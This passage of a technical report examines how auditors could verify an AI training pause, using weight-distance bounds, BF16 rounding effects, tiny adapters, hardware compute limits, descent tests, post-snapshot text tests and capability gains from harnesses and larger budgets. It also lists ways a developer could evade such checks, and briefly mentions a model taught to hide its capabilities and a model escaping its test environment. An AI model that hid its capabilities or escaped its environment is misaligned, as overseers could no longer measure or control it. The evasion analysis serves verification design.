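where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages forget old gradients. At 0.9 and 0.95, the settings they list for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5, the limit is 1.16. At 0.9 and 0.999, the defaults in the PyTorch training software, it is 7.27, though a weight would come close to that only if sudden large gradients followed a very long quiet period. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can add η·λ·|w|, where λ is the strength of the decay.

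Leaving weight decay aside, moving a weight by 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.00001 takes roughly 100 steps, or at least 86 by the exact limit. An auditor can use this limit to test a training record without re-running the training. Fifty steps at that rate can move a weight by at most about 0.00058, so if the developer declared 50 steps and a weight moved by 0.001, the record is false.

The minimum holds only if the auditor knows the learning rate and the optimizer. At ten times the learning rate, nine steps would be enough. Plain gradient descent has no such minimum, because the amount a weight changes in one step grows with its gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky also caution that their results may not carry over to newer optimizers such as Muon.

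Weights can also move without training. A developer can reorder the units inside a layer, together with their connections, which moves thousands of weights to new positions and leaves every answer the same. The auditor has to undo any reordering before measuring. Merging two checkpoints moves the weights as well. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a tool for tracing the ancestry of public models, recover the recipe of a merge by fitting

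y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

where y is a sample of the merged model's weights, x₀ is the same sample from the shared ancestor, x₁ and x₂ come from the candidate parents, and the βs here are the mixing proportions. For one public merge, the fitted proportions were within 0.011 of the published ones. They also score how much better a mixture fits than the best single parent. An exact merge scores near 1, a merge that someone trained further scores about 0.4, and an ordinary fine-tune with no merging scores about 0.25. An auditor with the complete files could simply repeat the declared merge and see what difference remains.

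The distance between two sets of weights puts no upper limit on the training that separates them, because weights don't move in a straight line. If each step moved a weight up or down at random, T steps would typically move it η√T. Ten thousand such steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would typically move it 0.001, the same distance as 100 steps in one direction. If the gradients alternate in sign, m shrinks towards zero while v does not, and the weight barely moves. A developer could also add a penalty for moving away from the snapshot to the error measure, then train for months without exceeding an agreed distance.

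### How many weights changed

The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of training, because it depends heavily on how the developer stores the weights. Developers commonly run models in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that usually rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changes. The training program usually keeps a separate 32-bit copy, the master weights, where the small changes add up.

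Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with up to 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning for 400 steps. At each step, about 99 percent of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99 percent of the BF16 weights stayed the same. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly reported that 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the weights changed per step across six open models. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that only 1.27 percent of the weights that changed in 32-bit arithmetic still differed after rounding to BF16. An auditor should therefore ask for the master weights, because rounding removes nearly all of a single step's changes from the BF16 file.

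The number of weights that differ does not grow in proportion to the number of training steps. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, fewer than 2 percent of the BF16 weights differed after eight steps, although about 1 percent changed at each step. Over a whole run, the number also depends heavily on the type of training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared published models with their starting points and found that 36 to 92 percent of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning usually has a lower learning rate, because larger updates make it unstable. If few weights differ, the reason may therefore be reinforcement learning rather than a short run.

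The result also depends on how the auditor defines a change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) treats two BF16 values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

### Reasoning gains in 26 bytes

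The auditor can also measure the difference by how much space it takes to record. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest of the common type described earlier, consists of two lists of numbers for each matrix. For a square matrix of width 8,192, that makes 16,384 numbers, or 32 KB at 2 bytes each. Adding the adapter can alter all 67 million weights in the matrix, so a weight-by-weight comparison would show 134 MB of changed data. An auditor who recognised the pattern could record the same change in 32 KB.

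Adapters can be much smaller still. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, replace a matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from a standard factorization of W, and P₁ to Pₖ are random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, which many matrices in the model can share.

Reinforcement learning that trained 13 numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95 percent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 and 120 numbers reached only 83 and 84 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to absorb every detail of the example answers, whereas reinforcement learning gets useful information only from each attempt's score, which holds at most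 one bit if the answer is marked right or wrong. The reinforcement learning run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem each time, so its scores held at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 KB.

They also trained the same model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of maths questions, including GSM8K and the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students:

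| Numbers trained | Size at 2 bytes each | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 201 KB | 92.8% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15 GB | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

An adapter of 392 bytes captured 87 percent of the average gain from training every weight. These results cover only mathematics, and Qwen models needed smaller adapters than Llama models. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems, in which case the 13 numbers may mostly bring out skills the model already had. This makes little difference for a pause, since the better model is available either way.

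The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a similar result with a larger adapter, in which a project called Tina substantially improved the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights for about $9.

### What the size of a difference limits

If b bits are enough to turn the snapshot into the new model, the developer could have made at most 2ᵇ models this way, so the training added at most b bits of information. For example, a 32 KB adapter can't hold a whole textbook that wasn't already stored in the snapshot.

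A small difference between two sets of weights does not limit how much computation went into producing it. There are 2²⁰⁸ ways to fill 26 bytes, about 4 × 10⁶², and a developer could spend any amount of computing time searching for the best one. The run with 13 trained numbers still took 90,000 attempts at problems, as many as a run that trained every weight on the same schedule would take. Jiang and colleagues report that collecting the attempts takes over 70 percent of the time in reinforcement learning with tools, so most of the work remains even when the adapter is tiny. They also cite a report in which successive versions of a model differed on average by 1.98 percent of a 1,024 GiB checkpoint, or about 20 GiB. So one ordinary update can produce a far larger difference than a complete run with a tiny adapter.

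Nor does size limit the gain in capability. What it does limit is the gap between a model's accuracy on the problems it trained on and its accuracy on new ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the adapter design of Morris and colleagues to derive limits of this kind. In the simplest textbook version,

gap ≤ √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

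with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of training problems, which must be a random sample that the snapshot had never seen. With b = 208, n = 7,500 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points. A small difference is therefore a reason to expect the gains to carry over to new problems.

The developer may also have used the computation to train another model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used only 100 problems to train adapters that made models without reinforcement learning imitate counterparts that had been through it. The adapters had 0.27 to 0.49 percent as many parameters as the models, and they matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning on two sets of maths problems for all four pairs of models tested. If a developer trained an adapter to imitate an undeclared branch in this way, the difference between the two sets of weights would stay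 small however long the branch had trained.

A 26-byte difference is also easy to hide. It is 52 characters in hexadecimal, which an employee could copy onto a slip of paper.

### The most that the chips could have done

To get a maximum for computation, the auditor has to look at the hardware. A group of n chips that each perform r operations a second can do at most

C = n·r·t

operations in t seconds. For 10,000 chips, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and 30 days (2.592 million seconds), C is about 10²⁵. No choice of optimizer, adapter or training method can get around this limit.

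The maximum holds only if the chip count is right and the developer can't exceed the assumed rate. The rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ is 40 percent of Shavit's figure for an H100, a realistic share for a large training run. A cautious auditor would use the chip's peak rate instead. If the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak, the maximum would be about 5 × 10²⁵. Undeclared chips would raise it further.

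By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, 10²⁵ operations would train a trillion-weight model on 1.7 trillion tokens. A maximum that high rules out very little, so the auditor has to subtract computing time that the developer can account for with replayed records. The table shows how much training could fit into the rest, with the safety fine-tune of 25.6 million tokens as the unit:

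| Share of computing time unaccounted for | Operations | Tokens for a trillion-weight model | Safety fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10²⁵ | 1.7 trillion | 67,000 |
| 1% | 10²³ | 17 billion | 670 |
| 0.01% | 10²¹ | 170 million | 7 |

Combined with the distance test, this still leaves a wide range for the number of training steps. Suppose one weight moved by 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.00001, and each step used 51,200 tokens, as in the safety fine-tune. Moving the weight that far would take at least 86 steps, and the chips could have run up to 34 million, or 340,000 if the developer can account for 99 percent of their time. Only better records of what the chips did would lower the upper figure.

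The hardware limit also doesn't set a definite limit on capability, since a developer that found a better training method could gain more capability from the same number of operations.

### Can the weights reveal the amount of training?

Researchers have tried to infer a model's training from its weights, and one project estimated the amount of training data. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) predicts how many images someone used to fine-tune an image model with an adapter. The researchers first made many adapters from datasets of known sizes. For each layer of an unknown adapter, their method finds the known adapter with the most similar singular values (numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions). It then predicts the dataset size that the most layers matched.

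To use this approach, an auditor would have to produce many practice runs that closely resembled the developer's own. The prediction is also just an estimate of the number of images, with no guaranteed limit. A developer could train on the same images for ten times as long without changing that number, and a developer that knew the method could adjust its adapter to look like one from a smaller dataset.

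Other methods recover different facts about the training:

- *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subjects in the fine-tuning data. It was robust to the choice of reference checkpoint when the researchers tried versions of a small language model from after 9, 12 and 18 passes through the data. That is an advantage for estimating a mix, but a method that works equally well after 9 passes and after 18 is a poor way to tell them apart.
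- *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for data that would have a similar effect to the real fine-tuning data. It takes the number of training steps as a known input, which is the very figure an auditor would be trying to check.
- *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier to mark which weights in a model someone has fine-tuned. An auditor with the snapshot can find the changed weights by subtraction, so the classifier would help mainly if the snapshot were missing.

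### Tests of descent

It is much easier to tell whether one model descends from another than how much training separates them, and the tests for descent are very accurate. A developer might claim to have trained a new model separately when it had started from the snapshot. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests such claims using the order of the units inside each layer.

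When a developer creates a new network at random, the order of these units is arbitrary, and further training changes the units but not their order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 tends to match unit 2, and so on. If the models started independently, the pairing is random. The test converts the amount of agreement into an exact p-value. If an auditor accuses a developer only when p is below 0.001, on average one in 1,000 independent pairs will lead to a false accusation.

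Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 possible pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. Llemma descends from Llama 2 through 750 billion further tokens of training, which took about 3 × 10²² operations by the rule of thumb. Vicuna is a much lighter fine-tune of Llama 2, but the test gave the same result for both models, a p-value of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the program could represent.

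A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that compares two sets of internal signals that a developer would have to shuffle in the same way. It also identified all 69 related pairs, but its p-values are not exact. When they trained two models on the same data from different random starts, this version gave a p-value of 0.027 at the last checkpoint, so a 5 percent threshold would have wrongly counted one model as descended from the other. A much stricter threshold would avoid this error and still catch the related models, whose p-values were close to zero.

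Comparing the models' outputs is less reliable. CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed from it more in its predictions than two independently trained models did.

The *modelDNA* tool needs only 100 to 300 MB of a typical 15 GB model. Bin Adil and Aamir tested 15 public models against eight possible parents, which gave 13 true pairs and 107 false ones. The tool ranked the right parent first in all 13 cases and accepted none of the false pairs. Even if the 107 false pairs were independent, which they were not, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.8 percent. The tool distinguishes a fine-tune from heavier further training mainly by how similar the weights still are, so it has the same weakness as the distance measure above.

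Researchers' labels for their test cases show what these methods are meant to detect. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven tests of descent on small networks, counts a model as a descendant whether it went through 30 more passes of training or only had random noise added to its weights. It counts models that learned from another model's answers as unrelated. Zhu and colleagues use the same rule, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no examination of the weights can detect this kind of copying. A test of descent would therefore not detect that a developer had trained a student on the snapshot's answers.

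An auditor without access to the new weights can search the new model's predictions for traces of the order of the snapshot's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* reports p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes of open models. Another version of the method needs only a few hundred tokens of the model's writing if the auditor can repeat the last part of the original training with the data in a different order.

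A positive test would not show that text came from an undeclared branch inside the company, because a paused developer is normally allowed to use its snapshot, and text from the snapshot would also test positive.

### Text written after the snapshot

A model can't have memorized an article that did not exist when its training ended. The auditor could therefore test the new weights on text published after the snapshot's date, with web search and other tools switched off. To allow for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others, it could score each passage x by

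s(x) = log(p_new(x)/p_snap(x))

where p_new and p_snap are the probabilities that the new model and the snapshot assign to the passage. The *Palimpsestic* paper uses a similar comparison with a reference model to reduce noise.

A high score might only mean that the new model predicts text better in general, so the auditor also needs similar unpublished passages, such as newspaper drafts. Suppose the auditor pairs 100 published articles with 100 unpublished ones that are otherwise alike. If the published article scored higher in 65 or more pairs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, as in the memorization test. The drafts must stay private, because a developer that had them could train on both groups and remove the difference.

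This test is most useful for a model that is supposed to be the frozen snapshot. If it has memorized later articles, somebody has trained it since. The result is harder to interpret for a model that resumed training after the pause, because the developer could have trained on a September article in either September or November. A positive result would also reveal little about the amount of training. Choi and colleagues found that a model's memory of a text is strongest just after training on it and then fades, so a few recent passes might look like many older ones.

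A negative result is weak evidence that no training took place. The developer could have trained only on older text or used reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems that contain no news.

### Repeated benchmarks

The auditor could also test the snapshot and the new model on the same benchmark. If the score rises, something about the system has improved, but the size of the rise is a poor guide to the amount of training. In the table above, training 13 numbers gave 91.8 percent on GSM8K and training all 7.6 billion gave 91.7 percent.

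Small changes may also be due to chance. A model that answers 80 percent of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a rise of 3 points on a fresh set of questions would prove little. Testing conditions can matter even more. Morris and colleagues give two GSM8K scores for the same untrained Qwen model, 76 percent in one set of experiments and 88.2 percent in another, which took its baseline from different researchers. An auditor who compared scores from two such set-ups could mistake the 12-point difference for the effect of training.

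An unchanged test score doesn't prove that training has paused, because the developer may have trained the model on skills the test doesn't cover or taught it to hide what it can do. A system can also improve while its weights stay the same, so a higher score doesn't prove that training took place.

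## Capability gains with unchanged weights

A developer could satisfy a verifier on claims (1) to (4) and still end a pause with a more capable system than it had at the start. Claim (5) is about the developer's best system, whose average score depends on three things:

J(M, H, b)

where M is the model with its frozen weights, H is the software around it and b is the computing budget for each task. Engineers call H the harness or scaffold. With M frozen, the developer can still improve the system in several ways:

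- A better prompt can include solved examples or tell the model to reason step by step.
- Better software can stop the model from repeating a failed command, or check that it has produced the file the task asked for.
- Tools let the model search the web or run code.
- Stored memory lets the system look up examples and earlier results that the model never learned in training.
- More computation lets the model reason for longer, or try a task many times and keep the best attempt.
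- Several copies of the model can divide a task between them or check one another's work.

None of these changes a weight. Training an adapter, however small, is still training and would breach claim (4).

### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving finished models. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

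CEG = C′/C

where C is the compute that trained the model and C′ is the compute needed to train an unenhanced model to the same score. A CEG of 5 means that the technique helped as much as five times more training.

Many of the techniques involve some fine-tuning, so they would break a ban on all training. Three with a measured gain left the weights alone:

| Technique | CEG | Computation per answer |
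|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much |
| LATS, a program that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times as much |

The LATS figure comes from a test in which GPT-3.5 using LATS beat a simply prompted GPT-4, although training GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute.

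These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers may report the benchmarks that favor their own techniques. When they recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with a different family of models, it was much lower. Developers have since trained models to reason this way by default, so a company that paused today could not get that gain again.

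### One model, two scores

The clearest recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so it is not simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, published on the same day. These are three of the six levels of reasoning effort:

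| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are each harness's best score. When both harnesses run at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points instead of 37.

The two harnesses differ in how much context they keep. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

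OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while using a sixth as many output tokens.

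ARC Prize treats Standard harness scores as the comparable ones because that harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its own developer designed, so comparing scores across the two is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness.

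OpenAI was already using these memory settings in its products in July, so the gap does not measure progress over time. A verifier who tested Astra in the Standard harness before a pause and in the Provider Adapter afterwards would record a large gain even if nothing had improved. But a developer that lacked such a harness and built one during the pause could make a real gain of this size. ARC Prize reaches commercial models over the internet and doesn't inspect their files, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word that both tests used the same weights.

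### Software that a model rewrites and budgets that grow

Building a better harness may not take much human work. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model with fixed weights revise its own harness. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. The model then proposes small edits, such as a rule to create required files earlier. The system keeps an edit if it raises the pass rate on at least one of two task sets and lowers it on neither.

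Edits to its harness raised the open model MiniMax M2.5's pass rate on a set of command-line tasks from 40.5 to 61.9 percent. The model never saw records of its attempts at those tasks, but the system used the pass rates on them to choose which edits to keep, so the gain on entirely new tasks is probably smaller. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) criticises other work for tuning and testing on the same tasks. MiniMax M2.5's starting harness was also deliberately minimal, which left more room for improvement. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) reports a much smaller gain from harness tuning, from 26.8 to 28.6 percent, with the same limit on interactions before and after.

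Giving a model more computation per task can make it more capable without new software or any change to its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this length rose for one recent model from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens took no particular technical skill and produced gains of up to 59 percent in simulated attacks on computer networks.

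The returns diminish, however. AISI found that each doubling of the computation budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so ten equal gains take 1,024 times as much computation. Extra computation helps mainly when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A developer that pauses training is still well placed to spend more computation on answers, because the pause frees thousands of chips.

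### More reliable, or able to do more?

A higher score may mean that the system now solves new kinds of problem, or only that it succeeds more often on problems it could already solve. To separate the two, researchers count how many tasks the system solves at least once in many attempts. If each attempt at a task has an independent 10 percent chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. A harness that raised the chance per attempt to 60 percent would therefore add 50 percentage points to the single-attempt score but almost nothing to the 64-attempt score.

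*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on LawBench, where the model predicts the charges in legal cases. A harness that looked up relevant examples in a stored memory raised a 20-billion-weight model's single-attempt score by 25 points, which put it 16 points above a 120-billion-weight model with the basic harness. With 64 attempts, the smaller model solved 56 percent of the tasks and the larger one 60 percent. On the hard questions in two other benchmarks, no selected harness beat the better of two alternatives, a larger model and the same model with more reasoning effort.

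Some gains came on questions that the basic harness had failed to answer. For one question about a film producer, the basic harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the producer's name and answered correctly 122 times.

Better software may therefore be a weaker substitute for training than the headline scores indicate. But small gains in reliability still matter in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of 20-step tasks, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. That improvement could be enough for researchers to leave a system running overnight instead of only trying it out.

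### Research during the pause

A developer can also use a pause to prepare for its next training run. Suppose a run would take 60 days and the pause delays it by 30. If researchers use that time to find a method that needs a third less compute, the run takes 40 days, and the new model arrives 10 days late instead of 30. The pause still sets the developer back, since its researchers might have found the method anyway.

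A ban on all training would slow this research, because researchers usually test a new method by training small models with it. They could still analyse old runs, write code and build new tasks for reinforcement learning. A narrower pause, such as OpenAI's in August, slows them much less.

The frozen snapshot can also produce training data. At the earlier rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 10,000 chips would generate about 24 trillion tokens in two weeks, though much of this might be useless. Davidson and colleagues describe a way to filter it. A model writes coding puzzles and solutions, a program checks the solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Only the fine-tuning is training, and in their example it took about 0.04 percent of the original training compute. A developer could generate and check the data during a pause, then fine-tune the model on the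 first day after it ends.

None of this makes claim (5) false during the pause, because the developer's best system has not changed yet. Claim (3) can also remain true afterwards if the developer declares every new training step. A developer could make all five claims truthfully and still resume training from a much better position. The parties could require the first training run after the pause to use only data logged before the pause began, but researchers would still know any better methods they had developed in the meantime.

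### Hashing the software as well

Cankaya's draft rule on commitments covers the software around a model (the harness) and everything else used to run it. Committing to these is technically easy because harness files are tiny compared with weights, although a developer should salt their hashes. *CoTrace* (2026), a paper on training agents to work at a command line, already builds on a hashable format for harnesses.

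If the parties agreed to freeze the harness, a hash would expose any later edit to it. It would also expose a change like OpenAI's two settings, provided the commitment included the configuration. Replaying a sample of requests could then show whether the developer was really running the committed version. But several kinds of improvement would get past a software hash:

- Employees can paste solved examples or better instructions into an ordinary request. These are inputs, so the committed files stay the same.
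- Stored memory may change with every task. The developer would have to freeze it or log each new version.
- Anyone can run the committed software 64 times and keep the best result. To catch this, the verifier has to measure how much computation goes into each task.
- The harness may run on an ordinary computer outside the monitored data centre and send in only finished prompts.

Some systems have no fixed harness to hash. *Turbo Harness* (2026) uses a small trained model to rewrite the harness for each task while the main model stays frozen. The developer could commit to the small model and the original harness, and the verifier could reproduce each edit from them. Training the small model during the pause would breach claim (4), even though the main model's hash would still match.

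False alarms would be common too, because a security patch changes the hash just as an improvement does. Developers should be able to fix known vulnerabilities during a pause, so the parties would need a procedure for approving changes. Another of Cankaya's sample rules could provide one. It would require approval before any use of an AI system, including internal use, and might require the system to pass a standard set of tests first.

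### Repeating the same tests

Capability tests address claim (5) more directly than hashes do, but the result depends on which harness the verifier uses. If the verifier uses its own fixed harness, a frozen model should score about the same before and after the pause, no matter how much the developer has improved its private software. The test would help detect a change in the weights, but it would miss every gain described here. To detect those gains, the verifier has to test the developer's best complete system, but the developer may present a weaker one.

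The computing budget poses a similar problem. AISI caps its standard cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, which keeps results comparable across models but understates what the models can do. A verifier could run one set of tests under fixed conditions and another with the developer's own harness at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the verifier has found only a lower bound on the system's capability.

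Tests also become less reliable when they are repeated. ARC Prize has to send its semi-private tasks to the companies whose models it tests. It requires them not to keep the data, but accepts that some tasks may leak and plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. A developer that knew the tasks could tune its software to them without making the system better at anything else. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 97.1 percent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-built harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. The verifier should therefore use new tasks of similar difficulty each time. The tasks also have to be hard enough to measure improvement, because a system that already scores 98.6 percent can hardly score higher.

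### If the promise was only to stop training

Many developers would reply that they promised to stop training and did so. On this view, better software no more breaches the pause than hiring another engineer does. The 2026 announcements support that reading, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to hold its systems' capability constant. Customers can also write better prompts and harnesses for any model they can use, so a developer could not prevent all such gains. A ban on such improvements might also block changes that make a system safer.

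This reply is convincing when the danger comes from training itself, such as a model escaping its test environment during a run. Keeping the weights fixed then achieves most of the pause's purpose. The reply is much less convincing if rivals have agreed to pause so that none of them gains an advantage, or so that safety research can catch up with capability. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that rules focused on training should extend to later enhancements and to how developers deploy their models.

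The parties could also allow for these gains in advance. Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators test a model with the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower bound, and set safety thresholds low enough to leave a margin for future improvements. Before a pause, that would mean testing the snapshot in several harnesses and with large budgets, then deciding whether the parties could accept a system that performs somewhat better than the best result.
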